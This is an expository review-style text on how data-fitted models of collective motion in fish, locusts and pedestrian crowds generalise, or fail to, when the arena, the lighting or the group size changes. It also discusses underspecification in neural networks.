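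D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-classifying network, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data. On the usual test, the copies scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. The spread increased less on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, where it was about twice as large as on comparable ordinary images.

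If the training data had pushed every network towards the same wrong rule, all 50 should have failed in much the same way. Their disagreement shows that more than one rule fit the data, and that the seed determined which one each network learned. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the networks might have learned the same wrong rule.

These results are six years old, and networks have changed a great deal since, but the problem remains. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats differences between seeds as a source of uncertainty that comparisons of medical-imaging models still tend to ignore. Gerigk and colleagues trained several modern robot models on the same two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and found that the network's design strongly affected which rule it learned. SmolVLA, a small model, never took the shortcut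 of following the viewpoint instead of the instruction, while larger models did. But it became highly prone to the shortcut when the researchers replaced its vision-and-language component with another. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models would avoid the shortcut.

### Schools that look alike

Biologists had the same problem long before they used networks. Trucco (2023) notes in *Applying collective motion models to study discordant individual behaviours* that models with different interactions, or different rules for the same interactions, reproduce the same collective patterns. The zone model with repulsion, alignment and attraction can make simulated fish swarm, swim in parallel or circle in a ring. Models without alignment can also produce these patterns, including some that use only attraction.

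Trucco looked at a finer detail, the single fish that briefly circles against the rest of the school. In simulations of 100 fish, this behaviour appeared both with all three interactions and with attraction alone, though with attraction alone the fish had to be unevenly spread around the ring. A circling school is therefore poor evidence for an alignment rule, even if a fish occasionally circles the other way.

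Different rules can also fit the same recordings when there is little data on fish that are far apart. For *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*, Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues (2026) filmed pairs of rummy-nose tetras in a hemispherical bowl, where the fish were typically about 5 cm apart. The fitted attraction and alignment grow with distance, peak at around 7 to 9 cm and decline slowly beyond about 12 cm. The researchers warn that this decline is unreliable because the fish were rarely that far apart.

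Even so, simulated pairs matched the recorded distributions very closely. The fit minimises the total squared error over all the data, so distances that make up 1% of the data have little influence on it. The simulated fish also stay close together, so the program seldom uses the doubtful part of the curve. A badly wrong value at 20 cm could therefore go unnoticed in both the fit and the rollout. The error would matter if a partner strayed, and separations above 20 cm did become common when a live fish swam with a virtual one that was too slow to keep up.

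### What locusts respond to

Young desert locusts march across the ground in huge bands. The standard explanation is an alignment rule from physics, the Vicsek model, in which each individual aligns with its neighbours, with some random error. In a dense crowd the errors average out, so orderly marching should appear once the density is high enough. Earlier recordings of locusts in a ring-shaped arena appeared to confirm this. But density and order tend to rise together, so the recordings could not show whether a locust responds to how many neighbours it has or to how consistently they move.

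In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to vary density and order independently. A live locust walked freely in the middle of a projected band, whose density ranged from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and whose order ranged from random directions to perfect alignment. Over 421 trials, how well the live locust aligned with the band depended strongly on order and not significantly on density, so even a sparse band was enough if it was orderly. The researchers also reanalysed the older arena data, allowing for statistical effects of group size, and found no effect of density there either.

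The next experiment tested whether locusts align with their neighbours at all. It placed a locust midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction, with each band 8 cm away in some trials and 50 cm away in others. If locusts copy their neighbours' heading, the animal should have marched along with the bands, since any attraction to the left and right would cancel out. Instead, most headed straight towards one of the bands.

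Sayin and colleagues found no evidence that locusts follow an explicit alignment rule. They propose that each visible neighbour excites the neurons that represent its direction, and that these excitations compete until one direction dominates. A locust that chases others as they move away from it ends up facing the same way they do, so a band can look aligned even though no member copies another's heading. In simulations, this mechanism produced orderly marching.

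The test with two bands was somewhat artificial, because each virtual locust disappeared after a tenth of a second so that the live one couldn't fix on an individual. Mechanisms other than the proposed one may also agree with the experiments. The alignment terms in the tetra models come from recordings, and the results make it harder to accept an alignment rule based on recordings alone, though they don't show that tetras lack one.

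Locusts also provide a real example of a hidden variable, which is whether they were reared alone or in a crowd. Those reared alone turned with a field of moving dots at least as readily as those reared in a crowd, but only the crowd-reared ones joined a virtual band of marching locusts. A model given only the neighbours' positions and movements could not predict this difference.

### When a wrong rule is good enough

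Someone who only wants to simulate the tank the data came from often doesn't need to know which rule is right. In the 25 cm tank, the centre rule and the wall rule produce the same action at every point, so their rollouts will never diverge. Either pair of epidemic parameters is good enough to forecast next week's infections while few people have caught the disease. De Haan and colleagues accept that mistaking a correlate for a cause does no harm while the situations in training and in use are identically distributed. A wrong rule can also pass a held-out test, because the test estimates the error on new data from the same source.

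The car with the dashboard light fails even on the roads where the data were recorded, because the connection between the light and braking depended on a person driving. Even in the same arena, a rule is reliable only if the relations it depends on still hold when the model is in control. The centre rule meets this condition, since r and w add up to 25 cm whoever steers the fish. The doubtful attraction curve meets it only as long as the simulated fish stay close together.

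Researchers can check some of these relations before they trust a model in a new setting. In a tank with a radius of 50 cm, r and w add up to 50 at every step, so a simple program could flag every input as unlike the training data. It could also flag each moment when two fish are further apart than the recorded pairs usually were. Neither check would detect a change in hunger, because a hungry fish and a fed one can have the same position, speed and neighbour.

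## What changes when the arena or the lighting is different

A new tank can make a fish model fail in two ways. It can put the simulated fish in situations that were rare in the recordings, such as open water far from any wall. It can also change how live fish behave in familiar situations. For example, the tetras that Calovi and colleagues filmed swimming alone turned away from the wall more strongly in smaller tanks, even at the same distance and angle.

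Let p(s) be the probability that a fish is in situation s, and p(a | s) the probability that it takes action a in that situation. Fitting a controller to recordings estimates p(a | s) under the recorded condition. If a new arena changes only p(s), a better estimate helps, provided the recordings include at least a few examples of the situations that are common there. If the new arena changes p(a | s), even a controller that fits the old recordings perfectly will behave wrongly in it.

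Whether p(a | s) changes depends on which variables s includes. If the only inputs are distance and angle to the wall, the animal will turn differently in different tanks given the same inputs. If researchers added the wall's curvature as an input and trained the model on all three tanks, a tank of another size would only change the value of a known input. They could do the same with light, or with any other cause they can measure and vary.

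### How walls shape the recordings

Tetras stay near the wall of a round tank even though they keep turning away from it. They glide in nearly straight lines between kicks, so the wall curves into their path. In the tank with a 25 cm radius, a fish that starts parallel to the wall and glides 7 cm, the average in the recordings, ends up pointing about 7/25 = 0.28 radians, or 16°, towards the wall (glides very close to the wall are shorter). Its spontaneous turns go left or right equally often. Their standard deviation is about 20° in open water but only about a third of that right beside the wall, so most of them are too small or in the wrong direction to take the fish away. In the largest tank, Calovi and colleagues found that single fish typically turned about 15° away from the wall at each kick and still spent most of their time very close to it.

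Recordings from a small tank therefore consist mostly of wall-following. In *Tuning social interactions' strength drives collective response to light intensity*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2023) filmed the same species in another tank, 25 cm in radius. About 46% of the tank's area is more than 8 cm from the wall, but in the brightest light only 1.3% of the data from single fish came from there. The estimated wall response fluctuated widely beyond that distance.

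This shortage would probably matter more in a larger tank. With a radius of 1 m, the wall's direction changes by only 4° over a 7 cm glide, so random turns should take a fish away from the wall more often. The spread of turns made more than 6 cm from the wall seems to carry over, since Calovi and colleagues found it was the same in all three of their tanks. They suggest using their model to test hypotheses in tanks of any shape, but a straight wall is flatter than any they measured, and a corner puts a fish near two walls at once.

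Walls can affect recordings over a longer distance in other species. The Mexican tetra has a surface form that lives in rivers and swims in schools, and blind cave forms that do not school. In *Kinematic analysis of social interactions deconstructs the evolved loss of schooling behavior*, Patch, Paz and colleagues (2022) filmed 20 surface fish and 28 cavefish from three populations. Each fish swam alone for 20 minutes in a round tank 111 cm across, about 20 times the length of the fish. The cavefish mostly stayed 2 to 5 cm from the wall, and the surface fish were most concentrated at about 7 cm.

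To measure how far the wall affected the fish's orientation, Patch and colleagues averaged cos(2θ), where θ is the angle between a fish's heading and a line perpendicular to the nearest wall. The average is −1 if the fish always swim parallel to the wall and 0 if they have no preferred orientation. It was close to −1 near the wall and approached 0 only more than 20 cm away from it.

A tank less than 40 cm across has no point more than 20 cm from the wall, so Patch and colleagues advise using a larger one to study swimming that walls do not dominate. Even in a tank 50 cm across, only 4% of the area is more than 20 cm from the wall, compared with 41% in the tank they used. They also reinterpret an earlier finding that surface fish use the whole of a 30 cm tank while cavefish stay at the edge. Every point in that tank is within 15 cm of the wall, so the whole tank may have counted as near the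 wall for surface fish.

The 20 cm figure describes the fish's positions and headings. It doesn't prove that they respond to a wall 20 cm away, because a fish that has just left the wall may keep its heading for a while. In rummy-nose tetras, which are also smaller, the turning response itself fades within about 6 cm.

### How light changes the responses

Light can change behaviour even in the same tank. Xue and colleagues filmed 1, 2, 5 or 25 tetras in hour-long sessions at five light levels, from 0.5 to 50 lux (50 lux is roughly the light in a dim living room). They then estimated the parameters of Calovi and colleagues' model separately for each level.

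| Average | 0.5 lux | 50 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Time between kicks, single fish | 0.31 s | 0.51 s |
| Distance covered per kick, single fish | 31 mm | 62 mm |
| Distance to the wall, single fish | 33 mm | 20 mm |
| Distance covered per kick, pairs | 23 mm | 50 mm |
| Leader's distance to the wall, pairs | 63 mm | 41 mm |
| Follower's distance to the wall, pairs | 70 mm | 53 mm |
| Distance between the fish, pairs | 76 mm | 67 mm |

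The change in the distance between the fish is the least certain, because the two averages have margins of error of 9 and 7 mm. The changes in kick length are many times larger than their margins of error. A model that matched single fish perfectly at 50 lux would keep simulated fish about 20 mm from the wall at any light level, but live fish in dim light swim 65% further from it.

In the model, the wall makes a fish turn by

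δφ(wall) = γ · exp(−(r/l)²) · O(θ)

where r is the distance to the wall, γ is the strength of the response, l is its range and O describes how it depends on the fish's angle to the wall. Both γ and l increased with light, while O hardly changed. It may seem odd that fish swim closer to the wall when it repels them more strongly. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the longer kicks, which make it harder to escape a curved wall, and changing only the kick length in their simulations showed the effect. Patch and colleagues found something similar in simulations of cavefish, where slower swimming was enough to increase the time spent away from the walls. The distance that fish keep from a wall is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they respond to it.

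The social responses followed a similar pattern. The strength and range of attraction increased with light, and the dependence on angles stayed the same. Alignment also became stronger overall in brighter light, even though its strength parameter, γ, fell, because its range, l, increased. In the formula that Xue and colleagues use, alignment at distance d is proportional to γ · d · exp(−(d/l)²), so its peak is proportional to γ times l. If γ fell by half and l tripled, for example, the peak would be 1.5 times as high.

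The model kept the same form across a hundredfold change in light, but most of its parameters had to change. As well as the wall and social terms, Xue and colleagues had to adjust the length and duration of kicks, the rate at which a fish slows down while gliding, and the size of its spontaneous turns. The peak speed of a kick showed no consistent trend. Some parameters levelled off in brighter light, so a model fitted at 50 lux might still work reasonably well at 5 lux.

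This is good evidence for the model's form, but weaker evidence that the model can predict behaviour at light levels it wasn't fitted to. The researchers estimated the parameters from recordings at each light level, then compared the simulations with recordings from the same level. A harder test would be to leave out the recordings at 1.5 lux, estimate the parameters for that level from the levels on either side, and check whether the simulated fish matched the live ones. If they did, light could become an input to the model.

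Light can affect whether fish move as a group, as well as how strongly they do so. In *Illuminance-tuned collective motion in fish*, Lafoux, Moscatelli and colleagues (2023) raised and lowered the light over about 50 rummy-nose tetras. In low light the fish did not form a cohesive group. As it got brighter, they first swam in the same direction and then circled steadily. Xue and colleagues found that their groups of 25 circled at every light level, and attributed this mainly to the size of the tank. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the group sizes and procedures differed, but they are a reason not to attribute circling to light alone.

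Patch and colleagues found that surface-dwelling Mexican tetras stopped forming coherent schools in the dark, but still tended to align and stay close when they came near another fish. A model that simulates darkness by switching off its social terms would therefore be wrong for these fish.

### Rooms, corridors and objects

A round, empty tank gives fish few choices about where to go. In *Collective departures and leadership in zebrafish*, Collignon, Séguret and colleagues (2019) observed zebrafish in two square rooms, each 30 cm wide, joined by a corridor 57 cm long and 10 cm wide. They filmed 12 groups at each of five sizes, from 2 to 10 fish, for an hour per group. The fish usually circled a room a few times before one left for the corridor. The others then followed, stayed behind, or split up. When both fish in a pair were in the same room, they left it together 92% of the time, but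 larger groups split more often.

A model fitted in an open tank has no data on fish leaving one room for another. It might still produce some departures, since the corridor opens at a corner of each room and a fish following the wall would reach it. But there is no reason to expect the right number of departures, or the right response from the fish left behind. The walls are opaque, so fish in different rooms cannot see each other, yet a formula based on the distance between them would still give an attraction. In the corridor, a fish swims between two close walls and is never more than 5 cm from the nearer one. A response fitted to one curved wall does not determine how to combine the responses to two.

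Individual differences also become more visible in this arena. Collignon and colleagues found that some fish led many more departures than others because they tried more often. Each attempt was about equally likely to succeed, whichever fish made it. The frequent leaders tended to be the faster swimmers in their group. If every simulated fish had the same parameters, they would all lead about equally often over a long run.

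Objects in an open tank raise similar problems. Séguret, Collignon and Halloy (2016), in *Strain differences in the collective behaviour of zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, put two identical cylinders or two floating discs in tanks at least 1 m wide. Groups of zebrafish stayed near the walls and the objects, and moved back and forth between the two objects. Over an hour they spent similar amounts of time at each object, although nearly the whole group was sometimes at one. A model in which each fish visited the objects independently could match the hourly distribution without reproducing the way the fish travelled together.

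The attraction also depended on the laboratory strain. Groups of ten AB fish spent more time near the objects than groups of ten TL fish. Researchers who used data from one strain to add a term for objects would have to check that term on the other strain before using it there.

Fish behaviour might depend on the tank the fish live in as well as the one they are filmed in, but the evidence for the home tank is weaker. In *Effect of Tank Size on Zebrafish Behavior and Physiology* (2020), Maierdiyali, Wang and colleagues kept zebrafish for three weeks in tanks of four sizes, then gave them all the same tests. Fish from larger tanks left a shelter sooner, which the researchers interpret as boldness, and could swim against a stronger current. Tank size made no significant difference to how quickly the fish reached a shelter or joined a shoal, or to their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

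Fish from every tank size were also quicker on average when they repeated the tests after the three weeks, so practice may explain some of the changes over time. The experiment concerns living space, so it doesn't show what happens when a fish moves from a small test arena to a large one. At most, it is a reason to record how the fish were housed.

### Pedestrians in unfamiliar layouts

People also behave differently in different spaces. Tordeux, Chraibi and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Pedestrian Speed with Artificial Neural Networks*, used recordings of volunteers walking round a closed corridor 30 m long and of others passing through a bottleneck. The corridor and the approach to the bottleneck were both 1.8 m wide. They fitted a standard formula that predicts a person's speed v from s, the average distance to the ten nearest people:

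v = v₀ · (1 − exp((ℓ − s) / (v₀T)))

v₀ is a person's walking speed with nobody in the way, ℓ is the space a person takes up, and T is the time gap, which is smaller when people walk faster at the same spacing. The estimates of v₀ and ℓ were almost the same in both layouts, but T was 0.86 seconds in the corridor and 0.48 seconds at the bottleneck. With people 1.1 m apart, the formula gives 0.45 m/s with the corridor's values and 0.75 m/s with the bottleneck's. A planner who used the corridor's values for an exit would underestimate the speed at that spacing by 40%.

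*Artificial neural networks predicting pedestrian dynamics in complex buildings* (Tordeux, Chraibi and colleagues, 2019) reports measured average speeds of 0.35 m/s in the corridor and 0.72 m/s at the bottleneck, although people at the bottleneck had only about 11% more space. Speed about doubled while the formula's input, the spacing s, barely changed, so more corridor data could not have corrected the formula.

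Tordeux and colleagues then trained a small neural network that also receives the relative positions of the ten nearest people. When they trained it in one layout and tested it in the other, its mean squared error was about 15% lower than that of the formula fitted to the same data. The network may still have predicted speeds poorly in the new layout. If the formula's error doubled there, the network's would be about 1.7 times the formula's error in the layout it was fitted to.

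Both approaches did best when the training data included both layouts, and the network's advantage then grew to about 20%. The network had no input identifying the layout, but it could partly infer the layout from how the neighbours were arranged. When the researchers fitted the formula to the network's predictions, the time gap was 0.68 seconds in the corridor and 0.50 seconds at the bottleneck, so the network had reproduced about half of the real difference. These tests measure one-step error, so they don't show whether a simulated crowd would flow through a bottleneck realistically.

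Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved visual-information-driven model for crowd simulation and its modular application*, note that most trained models of individual pedestrians have been developed and checked in only one geometry. Their earlier network worked in corridors, corners and T-junctions but not at bottlenecks, because it took in only the half of the surroundings in the direction of movement. People in a crowd at a bottleneck often move backwards, and the exit was then missing from the input. The new version covers all directions and receives the positions of both ends of the exit.

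Liang and colleagues trained the new network on recordings from all four layouts and tested it by rollout on separate recordings from the same four. It matched the real movement well and did better than a classical model. They also simulated a larger space made by joining familiar pieces, including a bottleneck that leads into a corner. While a simulated person is in the bottleneck, the program leaves out the corner's walls and treats the end of the bottleneck as the exit. When the person enters the corner, the program switches to the corner's walls and exit. This keeps the inputs similar to the training data, but it assumes that people who have just left a bottleneck take a corner as they would in a separate experiment, and that they don't look ahead to the next piece.

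The network in *A deep learning based approach for simulating pedestrian turning* also reportedly reproduced eight groups of experiments not used in its training. This is more convincing than a test on held-out people from the original experiment, because the outside data come from a different set-up.

Recent crowd simulators aim at a much wider range of places and are tested differently. *GROVE* (2026) generates pedestrians from written descriptions in hospital, office and home layouts. Its evaluation uses trajectory plots and realism scores from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. *CrowdVLA* (2026) presents qualitative examples from unseen environments, including one of a simulated person riding an escalator. These examples can reveal obvious failures, such as walking into a wall. The difference between speeds of 0.45 and 0.75 m/s at the same spacing would be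 much harder to see, and detecting it requires measurements of real people in the same kind of place.

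## What changes when the group is larger or smaller

A model fitted to recordings of paired fish describes how one fish responds to one neighbour. To simulate ten fish in the same tank and light, a researcher also has to decide how each fish responds to nine neighbours at once, and recordings of pairs contain no information about that.

### Ways to combine neighbours

Let f_j be the turn that a fish would make if neighbour j were the only other fish there, with turns to the right counted as positive. For n neighbours, the two simplest rules are

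sum: δφ = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n

average: δφ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n) / n

With one neighbour, summing and averaging both give f₁, so the two rules fit recordings of pairs equally well. With nine neighbours that each contribute a turn of 5° to the right, the sum is 45° and the average is still 5°. If a wall on the right adds a turn of 15° to the left, a fish with one neighbour turns 10° away from the wall under either rule. With nine neighbours, a fish that averages still turns 10° away, but a fish that sums turns 30° towards the wall.

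Other rules ignore some of the neighbours. A fish could respond to every neighbour within a fixed distance, so it would respond to more of them in a denser group. It could respond to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Or it could respond only to its most influential neighbours, those with the largest f_j in either direction. Suppose nine neighbours, listed from nearest to furthest, contribute turns of 0°, 2°, 12°, 3°, −4°, 3°, 2°, 6° and 3°. The nearest contributes nothing because it is at the distance where attraction and repulsion cancel.

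| Rule | Resulting turn |
|---|---|
| Sum over all nine | 27° |
| Average over all nine | 3° |
| Sum over the four within a fixed distance | 17° |
| Nearest neighbour only | 0° |
| Sum over the two nearest | 2° |
| Most influential neighbour only | 12° |
| Sum over the two most influential | 18° |

For a pair of fish that are close together, all seven rules give the same turn.

Telling some of these rules apart requires recordings of at least three fish. Katz and colleagues (2011) compared pairs and trios of golden shiners, a schooling fish about 5 cm long. According to *Computational and robotic modeling reveal parsimonious combinations of interactions between individuals* (Lei, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020), two neighbours' combined effect on a shiner's turning was close to the average of their separate effects, but their combined effect on its speed was between the average and the sum.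 For example, if each neighbour alone would make a fish speed up by 2 cm per second, the two together would make it speed up by between 2 and 4 cm per second. One animal may therefore need different rules for different actions.

In the hand-built tetra model, neighbours affect a fish's heading but not its speed, and the program draws the length of each kick at random. Leaving out speed responses would be a serious omission for some species. *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions* describes changes of speed as a fundamental part of how golden shiners and mosquitofish interact. Both species speed up to catch a neighbour in front and slow down for one behind.

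### From one fish to thirty

Gautrais, Ginelli and colleagues (2012), in *Deciphering Interactions in Moving Animal Groups*, built a model in stages and kept the results of each stage fixed in the next. They filmed barred flagtails, a reef fish, in groups of 1 to 30 in a round tank about 4 m across. There were five groups of each size, and each recording lasted two minutes. Single fish provided the spontaneous turning and the response to the wall. Pairs then provided the social response. In the resulting model, each fish adjusts its turning speed towards a target:

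target = wall term + (1/n) · Σ [a · v · sin(φ_j) + b · d_j · sin(θ_j)]

The sum runs over the n neighbours. The first term in the brackets is alignment, which depends on the difference in heading φ_j and strengthens with the fish's own speed v. The second is attraction, which depends on the neighbour's direction θ_j and grows with its distance d_j. The constants a and b set the strength of each term.

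Gautrais and colleagues simulated groups of five fish using the parameter values from pairs, with no further adjustment, and let each fish respond to all four others. The simulated groups matched the live ones well in alignment and spacing, but only because the formula divides the summed responses by n. Without that division, the fish responded too strongly to one another.

Each fish is less likely to respond to all the others in a larger group, so Gautrais and colleagues restricted the sum to Voronoi neighbours. To find these, the program divides the tank into cells, each containing the points closer to one fish than to any other. Two fish are neighbours if their cells share a border. The researchers thought a fixed number of nearest neighbours was unrealistic because a fish near the front of a small group might then respond only to those behind it, even if there were others some way ahead.

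The values from pairs carried over to groups of up to about ten. In larger groups, the simulated fish kept roughly the right distances but were too well aligned. The usual measure of alignment is polarisation, which is the length of the average heading:

P = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

Here u_i is an arrow of length 1 pointing where fish i is heading. The polarisation P is 1 if all the fish head the same way. If four fish out of five swim one way and the fifth swims the opposite way, P is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Live flagtails had high polarisation in groups of two and five, but low in the larger groups.

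Gautrais and colleagues then re-estimated the parameters separately for each recording. Spontaneous turning and the response to the wall showed no systematic change with group size, but alignment and attraction were weaker in the largest groups. With the new values, the simulations matched the recordings almost perfectly. Like Xue and colleagues' refitting at each light level, this shows which part of the model had to change but doesn't test whether the model transfers to new conditions.

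Gautrais and colleagues suspect that the cause is crowding. When they simulated a large group in open water, using the values from pairs, the fish settled about two body lengths apart. The tank already held the largest live groups that close, so those fish may have had little need to react to each other to stay close together. The researchers expect that fish with enough space would respond the same way in a group of any size, but they had no larger tank to test this in.

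The effect of group size is hard to test on its own because changing the number of fish also changes either the density or the tank size needed to keep density constant. If a group grows from 3 fish to 30 in the same tank, the density rises tenfold. Keeping the density constant requires a tank about 3.2 times as wide, which changes how often the fish meet a wall. One comparison can't separate these effects, but an experiment that combined several group sizes with several tank sizes could.

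### Changed rules or only a changed group

Gautrais and colleagues estimated how individual fish respond. Most other studies of group size measure the group as a whole, and a group's behaviour can change even if each member follows the same rule.

For *Body size affects the strength of social interactions and spatial organization*, Romenskyy, Herbert-Read and colleagues (2017) filmed Pacific blue-eyes (*Pseudomugil signifer*) in groups of 10 to 60 in a round arena 76 cm across. For each distance r from a fish, they calculated g(r), the density of other fish at that distance divided by the average density. With medium-sized fish, 13 mm long, g(r) peaked at about 3 cm in every group size, but the peak fell from 25 in groups of 10 to 6.5 in groups of 60.

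They converted g into a force with a method from molecular physics:

U(r) = −ln g(r), F(r) = −dU/dr

U is an effective energy, which is low at distances where fish are often found, and F is the force that would produce it. At the peak, U is −3.2 in groups of 10 and −1.9 in groups of 60. The estimated short-range repulsion was similar in all group sizes, but the attraction differed.

This is weaker evidence of a changed rule than it seems, because the arena stayed the same size and the average density therefore rose sixfold between groups of 10 and groups of 60. Multiplying the average density by g gives the density 3 cm from a fish, which rose by more than half (6 × 6.5/25 ≈ 1.6). The peak in g fell because the average rose faster. Romenskyy and colleagues also simulated the groups with a model in which fish only avoid and align with each other, using the same rules at every group size. Although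 the model has no attraction rule, the calculation produced an attractive force from the simulated tracks too, and the peak in g was again highest in groups of 10. The calculated force therefore describes how a group is arranged, and may be a poor guide to what each fish does.

Zebrafish in two rooms joined by a corridor also behave differently in larger groups. Séguret, Collignon and colleagues (2019), in *Loose social organisation of AB strain zebrafish groups in a two-patch environment*, filmed groups of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 20 for an hour each. As group size increased, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour fell and then levelled off at about 4 cm, with little difference between groups of 5, 7 and 10. Larger groups were more often divided between the rooms, and their fish more often crossed one by one. Whole groups of five left a room together about 121 times each on average (1,456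 times across twelve groups), compared with about 23 times for groups of ten (277 times across twelve groups).

A simple calculation from pairs would have predicted a smaller drop. In Collignon and colleagues' experiment, two zebrafish in the same room left it together 92% of the time. If each fish in a larger group independently followed the first with that probability, all four followers would leave in 72% of attempts in a group of five, and all nine would leave in 47% of attempts in a group of ten. If both groups made attempts equally often, whole-group departures would fall by a third, from 121 to about 80.

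The fish in larger groups may respond differently to each other, or they may combine the influence of more neighbours by the same rule. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't separate group size from density, and Séguret and colleagues point out that enlarging the rooms in proportion to group size would change how long fish stay in them.

### Less order where models predicted more

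In many models of schooling, larger or denser groups are more orderly because each animal averages over more neighbours, which cancels out random errors. Miller and Gerlai (2012), in *From Schooling to Shoaling*, found instead that larger groups of zebrafish spent more of their time disordered. They filmed four groups each of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 fish in a round tank 91 cm across and analysed five minutes of each recording. The groups were usually either well aligned or disordered, and spent less time in between. The distance to the nearest neighbour did not vary consistently with group size, so the larger groups were not simply packed more tightly.

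Part of the difference in polarisation (P) arises because P depends on group size even when fish head in random directions. For N such fish, P is typically about 1/√N, which is 0.45 for five fish and 0.14 for fifty. This effect can't easily explain why larger groups spent less time in the well-aligned state, where P is close to 1.

Miller and Gerlai suggest that fish in larger groups are less afraid. Two further experiments with groups of eight are consistent with this. The fish spent less and less time well aligned as they got used to the tank, both over five days of visits and over four hours of a single visit. If fear is the cause, it is another hidden variable, and a model fitted to the first five minutes could be wrong for the same fish in the same tank an hour later.

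Another possible explanation is the tank walls. A small group can line up by following the wall together, while a large one may spread too far into the tank. Miller and Gerlai reply that the large groups sometimes became as well aligned as the small ones, but less often. Séguret and colleagues cite work in which larger groups were more aligned in Nile tilapia but less aligned in golden shiners, so results from other species don't settle the question.

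### Pair models with five fish

Lei and colleagues used the hand-built pair model to simulate groups of five rummy-nose tetras in the 25 cm tank, testing several rules for combining the influence of neighbours. Each simulated fish added up its responses to k neighbours, which were the nearest, the most influential or chosen at random at every kick. The researchers compared the simulations with live groups of the same size on five observables: how compact the group was, its polarisation, the distance and heading of its centre relative to the wall, and how the fish rotated within the group. The table shows the average Hellinger distance.

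| Neighbours used | Nearest | Random | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

The average was 0.390 with no social response and 0.031 with all four neighbours. Two neighbours were enough for a good match, and a third made little difference unless the fish chose neighbours by distance or at random.

Responding to only one neighbour worked much better when that neighbour was the most influential one. If each fish responds only to its nearest neighbour, two fish that are nearest to each other ignore the rest of the group, so the group can break up. The most influential neighbour is often further away or heading in a different direction, and responding to it helps keep the group together.

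Adding the responses to all four neighbours worked in the model of tetras, but the model of flagtails had to average responses. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the species and the models differ. Also, when a group is already aligned and well spaced, a fish turns only slightly in response to each neighbour, so adding four of these turns may not do much harm.

Five fish are too few to distinguish well between the rules for choosing neighbours. With k = 2, the nearest and the most influential neighbours gave the same average. With k = 3, any two ways of choosing share at least two neighbours. Live tetras rotate around the centre of their group in the opposite direction to the group's path round the tank, because fish at the front slow down near the wall and those behind overtake them. The simulated fish rotated this way too strongly when they responded to two or more neighbours.

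The spacing matches well partly because Lei and colleagues multiplied all simulated distances by 0.87 before the comparison, a factor they chose to make the compactness of the group fit the live data. The unadjusted groups were about 15% too spread out. The factor doesn't affect polarisation or the angles, so the agreement on those is stronger evidence that the pair responses carry over to groups of five fish.

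Lei and colleagues also ran the rules on five small wheeled robots. The robots again formed a compact, aligned group when each responded only to its most influential neighbour, but they hardly coordinated when each responded only to its nearest. The robots' collision avoidance pushed close neighbours apart and hid the social response to them.

A trained network is harder to extend than a hand-built model. The tetra network takes exactly two fish as input, and its output includes the response to the wall, so running it once for each neighbour and adding the outputs would count that response several times. Papaspyros and colleagues used it for five simulated fish without retraining. For each fish, they kept the influence of the two neighbours for which the network gave the highest acceleration. The group stayed together and aligned, in what they call qualitative agreement with live fish. They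 illustrate this with a video, which is much weaker evidence than the nine observables they used for pairs. They chose two neighbours based on earlier work on groups of this species, including that of Lei and colleagues, so the pair data alone would not have been enough to build the five-fish simulation.

### Larger schools

Lei and colleagues removed the tank wall from their simulation to see whether it was holding the groups together. Five fish stayed together for more than two and a half hours of simulated swimming when each responded to its most influential neighbour, but drifted apart when each responded only to its nearest. When each fish responded to its two nearest neighbours, the group stayed together only if the range of attraction reached about 3.5 m, compared with 0.9 m when each responded to the single most influential neighbour.

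Both distances are far beyond 28 cm, where the pair data on attraction end. The comparison shows which rules could keep a group together in open water if the fitted curve continues the same way beyond that point, which nobody has measured.

Lei and colleagues also simulated groups of up to 70 fish in open water, with each fish responding only to its most influential neighbour. All the groups stayed together, with a typical radius of around 10 cm. That seems too compact for the larger groups, since 70 fish in the same space as 5 would be fourteen times as dense. Polarisation stayed above 0.7 in groups of up to 20 and fell in larger ones, which sometimes circled instead. The simulated fish followed the same rule throughout, so a loss of order in larger groups does not prove that individuals have changed their behaviour. For the same reason, Miller and Gerlai's result contradicts only some models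 of schooling. *The impact of individual perceptual and cognitive factors on collective states* extends this approach to 100 simulated fish and maps how their collective movement depends on the strength and range of the interactions, the random turns and the number of influential neighbours.

Another approach is to learn the combination from large groups directly. Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, tracked groups of 60, 80 and 100 young zebrafish and trained a network to predict whether a fish would be heading further left or right one second later. The network combines up to 25 neighbours as a weighted average:

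z = Σ Π_j W_j / Σ W_j

Π_j is the evidence from neighbour j for a turn to the right, W_j is that neighbour's weight, and a higher z makes a right turn more likely. The network learns how Π_j and W_j depend on the movements of the fish and neighbour j. If all the weights are equal, z is a plain average of the evidence. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the fish in effect responds to a single neighbour. The weights are always scaled to add up to 1, so z cannot be a plain sum.

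For turns of between 20° and 160°, this network predicted the correct side about 85% of the time. A network that could combine neighbours in other ways reached 85.6%, and one that used only the fish's own movement reached 60%. The network gave more weight to neighbours that were close, on a collision course, or moving fast in front or to the side. Typically 8 to 22 neighbours had some influence, and between 1 and 10 of them mattered more than the others. The results were similar for all three group sizes, but Heras and colleagues tested only predictions of single turns, not rollouts.

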